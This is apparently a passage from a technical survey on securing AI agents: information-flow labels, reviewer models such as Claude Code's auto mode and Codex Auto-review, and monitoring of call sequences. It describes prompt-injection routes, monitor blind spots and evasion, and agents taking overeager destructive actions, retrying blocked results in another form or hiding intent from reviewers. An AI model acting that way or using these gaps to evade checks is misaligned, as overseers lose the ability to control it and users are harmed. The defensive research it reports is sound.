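This quickly makes the support agent useless. Once it has fetched ticket 4182, its context contains Dana's complaint, which is untrusted, and the billing note, which Dana isn't allowed to read. Every later call inherits both restrictions, so the agent can't even send Dana a greeting. This problem is called over-labelling, or label creep.

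Costa and colleagues measured how much label checks reduce task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings and attacks planted in the data. An agent running on GPT-4o completed 84% of tasks without label checks, averaged across the four settings, but only 42% with a cautious tracker.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted data away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing an agent between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

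1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' results in variables, whose contents the privileged model does not see.
3. When the program needs to extract something from text, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter records each value's sources and permitted readers, and carries both over to anything computed from it.
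5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

For ticket 4182, the program would fetch the ticket, have the quarantined model summarise the complaint and replies, and send the summary to the address on file. Text planted in the ticket could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a second email.

A fixed plan does not protect the values inside the planned calls. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the program uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in a channel's messages and then emails him. Anyone who can post in the channel may be able to change the address without changing the plan. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the call.

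CaMeL is very secure in tests but completes few tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the full AgentDojo benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but this version completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw's own competing system completed 59.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much of this drop in task completion comes from the label policies. They ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each. CaMeL completed 67% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5 when the policies were off, and 37.5% with either model when they were on.

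The fixed plan alone stopped all but five attacks in 622 completed runs. Adding the policies stopped every attack but halved the number of completed tasks. The benchmark may understate the benefit of the policies because it favours fixed plans. In about two-thirds of its combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs an action that a normal program for the user's task would never contain. An attacker who only wanted to change the recipient of a planned payment would not need such an action.

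CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without label policies on 112 professional tasks that teams of agents carried out. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so the researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format. CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

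### FIDES: hiding values until the agent needs them

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent choose its next action after each result, as an ordinary agent does. It limits over-labelling by controlling what the model reads:

1. Each field of a tool's result arrives with a label.
2. If the label is stricter than the context's current label, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
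3. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. The answer goes into a new variable with the combined label.
4. The model can also open the variable, but this raises the label of its context.
5. A policy engine checks the labels before each call runs.

The support agent could leave the billing note in an unopened variable. The isolated model would summarise only the complaint and the replies, all of which Dana is allowed to read, and the agent would pass the summary to `body`.

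The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | No label checks | Cautious tracker | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed 50% of tasks on average, 8 points more than the cautious tracker but far fewer than an unprotected agent. The exception was travel, where the policy let many tools run even after the agent had read untrusted text. The cautious tracker therefore did not reduce task completion there, while FIDES still required GPT-4o to handle variables, which it often did badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the cautious tracker grew to 16 points.

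Some tasks go uncompleted because the policy deliberately prevents what they ask for. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and do what it says.

In the tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with them on. The checks are more important in FIDES than in CaMeL because a FIDES agent can open a variable, read planted text and change its plan. After that, only the policy engine can block a harmful call.

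### NeuroTaint: inferring influence afterwards

CaMeL and FIDES label a value according to what could have influenced it, while NeuroTaint, described in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), aims to identify what actually did. It reads the log of a finished run and builds a graph connecting sources, such as web pages and incoming emails, to later calls that could do harm. It also saves labels with anything the agent puts in long-term memory, so that it can trace a value the agent uses days after storing it.

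For each potentially harmful call, NeuroTaint searches the arguments for content from the source. It checks for planted markers, then shared wording, then similar meaning, and finally compares the arguments with small pieces of the source. If it finds nothing, it shows a model the context with the source replaced by a neutral placeholder and asks whether the agent would still have made the call. A "no" suggests that the source influenced the decision.

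Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, with agents running on GPT-4.1 mini. In half of them, the source was meant to influence the call. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these 200 (6.5%) and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 200 (8%). Most of the misses involved content that had changed a lot through repeated rewording or storage. Most false alarms came from arguments that covered the same topic as the source or repeated information the model already had.

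The comparison's own version of FIDES missed 92 scenarios and wrongly flagged 106. The comparison treated any known path from a source to a call as evidence of influence, whereas FIDES was designed to block calls that break a policy, so these results do not show that FIDES is worse at preventing leaks.

NeuroTaint runs after the agent has acted, so it does not reduce the number of completed tasks. This also means that it could show how the billing note reached Dana but could not stop the email. The auditing adds an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution.

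### FlowSeal: intercepting writes and shares

An outsider can also get private data without planting any instructions, by asking the agent to help with a shared document. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) designed FlowSeal for this problem in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* and left prompt injection to other defences.

In FlowSeal, the user or the software first registers each sensitive record with its owner and permitted recipients. When a tool result contains one of these records, FlowSeal logs that the agent has read it. From then on, an interceptor outside the model examines every call that writes or shares something. It allows calls to trusted recipients and blocks calls to blacklisted ones. For unknown recipients, it sends the proposed text and the relevant records to a separate reviewer model that answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". After a block, the agent can ask the record's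 owner for permission.

Shim and colleagues ran 105 scenarios three times each with DeepSeek-V3.2. When an outsider invited the agent to fill in part of a shared document, it leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items with a detailed consent procedure in its prompt and 0.5% with FlowSeal. Across eight types of attack from several benchmarks, the leak rate with FlowSeal never exceeded 3.3%. FlowSeal agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best prompt-based defence.

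But those harmless tasks required no sensitive information. In another test, the owner was willing to approve a legitimate request for private records. FlowSeal agents delivered 32.7% of the approved items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for agents with prompt-based defences, apparently because FlowSeal agents asked for permission less often. An assistant that regularly has to share private records would therefore lose far more usefulness than the harmless tasks suggest.

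The researchers also replaced the separate model with a rule that blocked every write the model would have examined. The agents then leaked 1.3% of items in the shared-document attack but completed none of the harmless tasks, because every recipient was unknown and owners did not answer requests. With a rule that always allowed these writes, the agents leaked 24.9%. Label tracking alone brought back over-labelling in its most extreme form, and the system was usable only with the separate model's judgement.

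### When a secret changes a choice

Suppose the support agent has two approved templates, one that confirms a refund and another that asks the customer for identification. It reads the billing note about possible abuse and sends Dana the second. None of the email's text comes from the note, but a customer who knows both templates could guess that the company suspects her. The Claw study tested for this kind of influence by varying a person's income and checking which product tier the model chose.

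The formal property that rules it out is called noninterference. For any two versions of the note, A and B, it requires:

```
P(what Dana sees | note A) = P(what Dana sees | note B)
```

The definition compares probabilities because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. It is much stricter than a ban on copying, since the note is not allowed to make either template even slightly more likely.

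FIDES deliberately guarantees less than full noninterference. It restricts where secret data can go, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about that data. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would essentially forbid publicly visible calls after any call that reads a secret.

FIDES can still catch the templates in some cases. If the model opened the note, its later arguments would carry the note's label, and a policy could refuse them. But FIDES also lets companies write policies that accept very short answers, such as yes or no, from restricted data, though the tests did not use this option. Accepting such answers is sensible when the concern is prompt injection, because "yes" leaves little room for a planted instruction. It is riskier for secrets, because one word can reveal whether the company suspects Dana.

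In CaMeL, if a program sends an email only when a secret condition holds, the call inherits the condition's label and the policy can refuse it. But Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss a secret's influence when the secret causes the program to skip a step, because the interpreter labels only the steps it runs. Denning had described this weakness decades earlier.

Untrusted text can also influence which action a program takes. A CaMeL program might issue a refund if the ticket reports a duplicate charge and send a standard reply otherwise, so what the customer writes determines which happens. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They do not count it as a violation, since both actions were already in the plan, and the employee may have wanted the program to work this way. The company still has to decide whether a customer's unverified claim should be enough for a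 refund.

NeuroTaint identified 37 of 40 scenarios in which a source affected the agent's decision without leaving recognisable text in the arguments. These scenarios involved untrusted text redirecting an agent. They did not test whether an outsider could infer a secret from the agent's choices. The test also relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would otherwise have done.

Shim and colleagues tested whether an agent could disclose information through its choices. An outsider gave the agent a list of true and false statements about someone and asked it to delete the false ones. The agent wrote nothing sensitive, but it confirmed the true statements by leaving them in place. It leaked 75.6% of the sensitive items with the prompt-based consent procedure and 2.3% with FlowSeal. FlowSeal leaked less because its second model compared the proposed edits with the protected records, but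 this rate was measured in tests and is not guaranteed.

### What the guarantees assume

A label policy always gives the same decision for the same labels, which no model-based judge can guarantee, but its decisions are only as reliable as the labels. Costa and colleagues treated a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This was reasonable for testing the policy engine, but a company can't know in advance which fields future attacks will use. Confidentiality labels can also be wrong. Software may infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although the company may have shared it more widely. If an employee pasted the billing note into a reply field, the note would probably get a label that lets Dana read it.

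The tracking also has to cover every route a value can take, much as Anderson required a reference monitor to check every access. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each of three agents with CaMeL, but the labels stopped at the boundary between agents. A coordinating agent summarized job applicants' data from a database and put the summary into its instruction to a notification agent, which treated the entire instruction as trusted. Text planted in the database made the notification agent email the data to an outside address, although each agent had followed its own rules. A record of the message between the agents would have shown database content inside an instruction.

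The researchers fixed this by sending data between agents separately from instructions, with its labels attached. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the fix. The fix lowered completion of the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average. Garby and colleagues found a similar boundary inside CaMeL, where the code that retries a failed program runs outside the label tracking.

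Most useful agents need some way to relax a label, which is called declassification for confidentiality labels and endorsement for integrity labels. Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda, a programming language for which they have a computer-checked proof of a form of noninterference. The proof covers every program in the language, though it ignores what an outsider could learn from whether a program finishes. The model that writes the agent's program can endorse particular untrusted values, but only before it sees any outside data.

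This agent completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Without endorsement, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% for Qwen3.7-plus and from 65% to 54% for MiMo-v2.5. With endorsement, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. A genuine bill and a false one in the same file get the same label, so the company has to either trust the file or give up the task.

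FlowSeal's confidentiality theorem has a similar exception, since it holds unless the second model wrongly answers "SAFE". The measured leak rates are therefore a better guide to FlowSeal's reliability than the theorem.

A perfect record of where a value came from doesn't show that the value is right. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes information that influenced a decision from evidence that supports it. If the support agent misread the ticket and told Dana that her refund went through on 5 April, the email would still pass both checks, because the date came from a trusted source and Dana was allowed to see it.

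## Using a second model to judge each call

A colleague reading the ticket would probably notice a wrong refund date that a label check misses. Some companies try to automate this judgement with a reviewer model, a separate model that reads an agent's proposed call and approves or blocks it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a reviewer with their coding agents. Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI introduced Auto-review in Codex in April. Both replace permission prompts, which interrupt long tasks and which many developers approve without reading. In a test by Anthropic, auto mode caught far more planted dangerous commands than people answering permission prompts did. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August, and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow.

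### How auto mode decides

An action in auto mode can go through up to five steps:

1. Claude Code compares the action with the user's own rules, which can allow it, deny it or require a prompt. A match usually settles the matter, and the classifier never sees the action.
2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder run without review, apart from a few protected files such as Claude Code's own settings. Developers can inspect these edits later through version control.
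3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. A fast filter answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the filter flags the action, the same model reads the same material again, reasons in writing and makes the final decision.
5. A blocked action does not run, and the agent receives a reason. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

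A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them. If it finds something that looks like a planted instruction, it adds a warning to the agent's context. The probe does not approve or block later calls.

The classifier works from rules in ordinary English, which Anthropic's configuration guide arranges in four tiers. Hard-deny rules block an action whatever the user wants, and the built-in one covers data exfiltration. Soft-deny rules block destructive actions such as a force-push, which can overwrite a shared project's history. Exceptions can override a soft-deny rule, and so can a user who asks for the exact action, for example with "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo".

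Another default rule comes close to the semantic authorization that Dong and colleagues describe. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks sensitive details in an outgoing message unless the user's own words authorised them for that recipient. Under this rule, the employee's request for a summary of ticket 4182 would authorise the support agent to include the refund date, but arguably not the billing team's note about possible abuse. The classifier would have to decide whether the request covered the note.

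Companies also list the repositories, domains and storage they trust, and the classifier treats any other destination as external. The list is easier to write than a table of every permitted flow, but a model has to interpret it each time. Even a hard-deny rule works only if the classifier recognises that it applies. For a firmer limit, Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule, which software enforces before the classifier runs.

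If a user's allow rule approves commands by how they begin, it can also approve a destructive argument later in the command, and the classifier won't check it. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules by default. An optional setting suspends all of the user's allow rules for shell commands, but this delays each command.

### How Auto-review decides

Auto-review relies on a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses an agent's commands can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation, describes the process:

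1. The agent works inside the sandbox. In the usual setup, it can read files, edit those in a specified folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network.
2. To go beyond these limits, it has to request approval.
3. The request goes to a reviewer, which is another Codex agent with the single job of deciding whether this action should run.
4. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If not, the agent gets the reasons and an instruction to find a materially safer approach or ask the user. The instruction also forbids it from seeking the same result through a workaround.
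5. Three denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn.

A user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer receives the override and can still refuse the retry if the policy does not let users waive that kind of denial.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The agents carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox. Auto-review, a second model, judged the other 720, all of which would have interrupted someone under manual approval. It approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

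Auto-review therefore never judges 93% of these actions. This is reasonable for a command that can affect only a scratch folder, but the folder it can affect might hold the only copy of someone's work. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises companies to fix the sandbox rather than teach the reviewer to approve those actions.

The support agent's email would need a different setting, because it goes through a tool rather than a shell command. Auto-review examines a tool call if the tool's annotations or the configured approval mode require approval. The tool's provider writes the annotations, so a company that wants every `send_email` call reviewed should set the approval mode itself.

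### What the reviewer should read

The two companies give their reviewers different material:

| Material | Auto mode's classifier | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's private reasoning | No | No |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Earlier tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones |
| Tool results | No | Relevant ones |
| Further facts | Project instructions; selected facts that software looks up | Its own read-only checks, which it rarely makes |

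Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. For example, an agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that it was sure it owned the files. Withholding tool results protects against prompt injection, because planted text usually arrives in a result. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't need to read the file to catch the upload, because the upload conflicts with the user's request.

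Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs but didn't publish the figures. When the classifier could read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on overeager actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for. Anthropic's set of real overeager actions has only 52 cases, so a difference of two or three misses could be chance.

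Anthropic's review of its own security tests offers evidence both for and against withholding the agent's words from the monitor. Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor, but the research model's reasoning revealed its intrusion.

Withholding tool results makes provenance much harder to judge. Suppose the support agent has emailed the wrong Dana, or has emailed the right one but wrongly told her that her refund went through on 5 April. A reviewer with auto mode's inputs would see the request to email the customer and the email itself, but not the ticket, which contains the correct address and date. Both mistakes would therefore look fine. A reviewer with Auto-review's inputs could compare the email with the ticket, provided the compact transcript included it, but would then also be reading text that anyone who can open a ticket can write.

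Anthropic accepts this tradeoff. In its own example, an agent deletes a job whose identifier the user never mentioned. The classifier can't tell whether the agent found the identifier in a query or made it up.

Missing context can also cause false alarms. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a command that deletes the folder named by a variable, whose value came from earlier output. The classifier blocks the command because it never received that output. The agent can rerun the command with the actual path written out, or the user can name the path. Either way, the classifier's input then includes the path, but it still doesn't show how the agent arrived at it.

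*Parallax* (2026) reports a similar problem in a test of its own system on 50 harmless actions. In one run, a model evaluator blocked four commands that it couldn't fully interpret without knowing the agent's state. In another run it blocked none, although those commands went through the same steps both times. *Parallax* attributes the difference to the model's variability, so inconsistency may explain some of the errors that seem to come from missing context.

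A system can give a reviewer more facts without giving it more of an attacker's text. Before a command that might discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks which changes exist and passes the results to the classifier. It also checks whether a repository is public and passes that on. An application can also attach a note to a tool result, and the classifier reads the note but not the result.

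For the support agent, the company's software could compare the address in `to` with the ticket record and attach a note that the two match. The reviewer would then know where the address came from without seeing the customer's text. This works only for facts that someone anticipated. A note that the refund was on 5 March would require software that can identify the relevant date, and a note that copied the complaint would expose the reviewer to injection again.

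Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) still lists the choice of what to show a monitor as an open question. Its tests involved coding agents, whose context can be enormous, and it warns that extra material raises costs, adds delay and can make a monitor less accurate.

Auto mode's inputs may also be changing. According to Anthropic's current documentation, when Claude Code sends the classifier requests itself, it strips tool results from them. In many newer sessions, Anthropic's server instead reviews the calls as part of the main model's requests, so the classifier column in the table may not describe those reviews.

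### Published error rates

Both companies published results when they introduced their reviewers:

| Reviewer | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto-review | Real escalations that OpenAI staff had approved | Approved 99.1% |
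| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | Blocked 90.3% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic injections: running outside code, stealing secrets, uploading data | Blocked 99.3% |

If the 17% means nine misses in 52, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

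Auto-review's 90.3% means a miss rate of 9.7%, but this doesn't show that it is the better reviewer. OpenAI's overeager cases were synthetic, Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many there were, and the two companies used different criteria for what to include. The 99.3% also depends on the choice of categories, and it fell to 90.2% once OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review mostly allowed the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

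The 99.1% figure counts an action as acceptable if a user had approved it, but people approve nearly every prompt. Some of the 0.9% that Auto-review refused may have been actions the users should have refused too.

All these figures describe the versions from spring 2026. Auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Code now uses Sonnet 5 by default for the classifier requests it sends itself. Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning. OpenAI found that more capable models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user wanted, so newer versions may well make fewer mistakes.

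Of the calls that the fast filter flagged, auto mode's written reasoning step cleared about 95% of the harmless ones, but also about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the exfiltration attempts. The reasoning step reviews only flagged calls, so it can't catch one that the filter missed. A company that cared much more about leaks than about interruptions could leave this step out and let the filter block about one harmless call in 12.

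Anthropic examined the overeager actions that the classifier allowed. In most of them, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it took a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

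Under the current documentation, a user consents to a dangerous action only by naming both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. One approval covers one action unless the user says otherwise. But these rules are instructions to a model, and the published results don't measure how reliably the model follows them.

Restrictions are easier to state than permissions. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier reads this in the conversation and blocks any push until the user lifts the restriction. But in a long session, Claude Code may condense earlier messages to save space, which can remove the restriction. Only an ordinary deny rule prevents this loss.

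### When most alarms are false

Neither company has published the share of calls that are harmful. If 10 in 10,000 were harmful, a reviewer that catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones would block nine harmful calls and about 40 harmless ones, so about 18% of the calls it blocked would be harmful. If 100 in 10,000 were harmful, it would block 90 harmful calls and still about 40 harmless ones, so about 69% of the calls it blocked would be harmful.

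OpenAI's snapshot is consistent with harmful calls being very rare. Auto-review refused 0.9% of the escalations that users had approved. At that rate, 720 harmless escalations would produce six or seven denials. The snapshot contains seven, so most of those denials may have been false alarms.

A false alarm is much less disruptive here than in an ordinary security system, where an analyst has to investigate it, because the agent gets a refusal and tries something else. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds an alternative, and OpenAI reports a successful recovery in more than half of cases. Blocking 40 harmless calls to stop nine harmful ones can therefore be worthwhile, though it would not be if each block ended a task that had run for hours.

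Retries also carry a risk, because an agent pursuing a particular result may attempt it in another form, and each attempt gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. Both products therefore stop or hand control to the user after repeated refusals. In an interactive session, the limit of three refusals in a row catches an agent that keeps retrying, but an allowed action in between resets the count, so both products also have a longer-term limit.

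### Tests by outside companies

In August 2026, Anthropic published results from two outside companies. One of them, Apollo Research, spent two weeks looking for harmful actions that auto mode would allow. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, ran the classifier on existing benchmarks for monitors, and tested it against simulated attackers. The attacks covered data exfiltration, broader failures and safety-related threats.

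Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context. The changes cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%, measured across both those attacks and a held-out set that Anthropic never saw. On the held-out set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

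This result is convincing because it extends to held-out attacks. An improvement only on attacks Anthropic had seen could have come from patching those cases. The result also suggests that some of auto mode's earlier misses came from a lack of facts rather than poor reasoning, which supports giving reviewers selected context. However, Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes raised the false-positive rate, so part of the gain could have come from blocking more calls of every kind.

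The other results come from Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection test. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This looks like strong evidence for the reviewer until one compares it with the runs without a reviewer:

| Agent | No permission checks | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

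If each of the three Claude models faced all 720 attempts, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so the test is mainly evidence that the models resisted these attacks themselves. It shows very little about how well auto mode would protect an agent that an attacker had hijacked. The zero is also uncertain, because no successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and repeated runs of the same 72 scenarios are not independent.

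The test is more informative about OpenAI's product, because the unprotected agent often failed. The rates correspond to 137 successful attacks without checks and 42 with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Some of that reduction may be due to the sandbox rather than the reviewer, because OpenAI's unrestricted mode removes both and the test did not separate their effects.

Anthropic commissioned the test and had an obvious interest in the comparison. Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic. It also gave both agents the same browser tools, but these left out safeguards in each company's own browser extension. The test covered the versions available on 17 July. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the results.

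Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation before believing it had solved prompt injection. Later in August, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he described an outside researcher's report of an attack on auto mode that usually succeeded. OpenAI's own testers had already misled Auto-review into approving commands.

### What the companies do not promise

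Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, and arguably a step back for those who examine every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such reviewers ever to give the deterministic guarantees that a label policy or a list of permitted recipients gives.

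A reviewer can also miss harm because it judges a call by what the call appears to do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes how auto mode allowed two commands that matched the user's request exactly but had hidden destructive effects.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ more on what a reviewer can do about a model with aims of its own. Anthropic points out that hidden reasoning doesn't help such a model if the action itself breaks a rule. It also recommends monitoring the model's reasoning to catch bad intentions behind harmless-looking actions. OpenAI warns against relying on Auto-review for this purpose at all, because a model hiding its intent could write a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

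## Judging a sequence of calls

A reviewer can judge every call correctly and still miss harm that several calls cause together. Suppose an employee asks the support agent to check one customer's account. Looking up that customer is routine. If the agent then looks up 5,000 customers, it has copied the database, although each lookup is as routine as the first.

Whether a monitor notices depends on its unit of judgement, meaning how much activity it considers at once.

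| Unit | What the monitor would see |
|---|---|
| One call | A normal lookup of one customer |
| A window of the last 50 calls | 50 lookups in a row, which could be a busy afternoon |
| One agent's whole session | 5,000 lookups for a task that needed one |
| Several agents' sessions together | 5,000 lookups, even if 50 agents made 100 each |

### A permitted read and a permitted send

Two calls can be enough to cause harm if one collects data and the other releases it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy individual invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent was allowed to read the invoices,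 and the auditor is an approved recipient, so sending the file is harmful only because the agent had already put the invoice rows in it.

Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if the call itself reveals it, and cumulative if detecting it requires relating the call to earlier events. Cumulative harm doesn't require an attacker. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts harmless-looking steps that are unsafe together as unintended behaviour, even when nobody has tampered with the agent's instructions or surroundings.

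Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to catch cumulative violations. It records which data each file came from, a form of label tracking, and compares the effect of the next call with the user's restriction. In a test on scripted cases, it caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones, with five false alerts in 120 harmless cases. Without its memory of earlier events, it caught only 16 of the 80 cumulative ones.

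These results assume a complete and trustworthy log. When part of the log was missing, the monitor caught 51 of the 80. It also blocked calls it couldn't assess, so agents completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks.

People also need to see the history. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55.0% of unsafe requests, while another group who also saw the exact arguments, the user's restriction and a log of earlier events approved 32.5%.

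### Counts and budgets

The simplest way to detect 5,000 lookups is to count the calls. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a study of attacks that run up an agent's costs, uses caps of 10, 15 or 30 tool calls per session. Any of these caps would stop the agent from copying the database, but would also stop many long coding tasks. An advantage of caps is that they can be applied mechanically. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes budgets as a fixed point at which an agent must stop, hand over to a person or undo its work.

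*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) sets different limits for each task. Some come from the user's request, such as a maximum of three emails. Others come from earlier runs of similar tasks and cap the total number of calls, the number of calls that change something or contact an outsider, and the amount of text the model processes. The table shows the percentage of prompt-injection attacks that succeeded as the researchers added each kind of rule.

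| Rules in force | AgentDyn benchmark | Telecoms tasks from DTap benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 42.3 |
| Limits on single calls, from the request | 22.4 | 17.2 |
| Adding limits on totals, from the request | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| Adding a list of tools that similar tasks use | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Adding thresholds from earlier runs | 1.4 | 6.4 |

Limits on totals helped a lot on AgentDyn but only a little on the telecoms tasks, where the thresholds from earlier runs stopped no further attacks. These limits work when an attack makes the agent do more than usual, so they can't catch one harmful email in a session of normal length.

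Du and colleagues set each threshold at the 95th percentile of earlier harmless runs, so about one harmless run in 20 would exceed it. When a run crosses a threshold, the system therefore holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half, rather than ending the task. A company that wants a firm ceiling on lookups would have to set an explicit limit.

*CASEL* (2026) adds up the estimated harm of each call the agent runs directly, and blocks direct execution once the total would exceed a budget. Unlike a plain count of calls, this total can give a deletion more weight than a lookup. If each lookup had an estimated harm of 0.01 and the budget were 5, the agent could make 500 lookups. The expected harm from these calls stays within the budget only if no estimate is below the true expected harm. Estimates that are right only on average don't meet this condition, because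 some will be too low.

### Rules about order and models that read transcripts

A company could also forbid certain sequences, such as emailing an outside address after reading a billing note. This rule would disable the support agent, just as over-labelling did. A statistical model can be less rigid. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes ChainWatch, which uses a hidden Markov model, a method for inferring an unseen state from a series of visible events. ChainWatch infers which of six stages an attack has reached from the agent's tool calls.

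A language model can judge a sequence of calls by reading the whole transcript, without a list of forbidden sequences. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents this way, after they have acted. According to IT Brief Australia, the system covered tens of millions of transcripts in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. It flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many incidents both the monitor and the employees missed.

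### Reading a model's internal activity

When a language model reads a transcript, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, built a monitor called TACIT that gives the transcript to Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B and applies a probe to the numbers inside that model, so TACIT doesn't need access to the internals of the agent it monitors.

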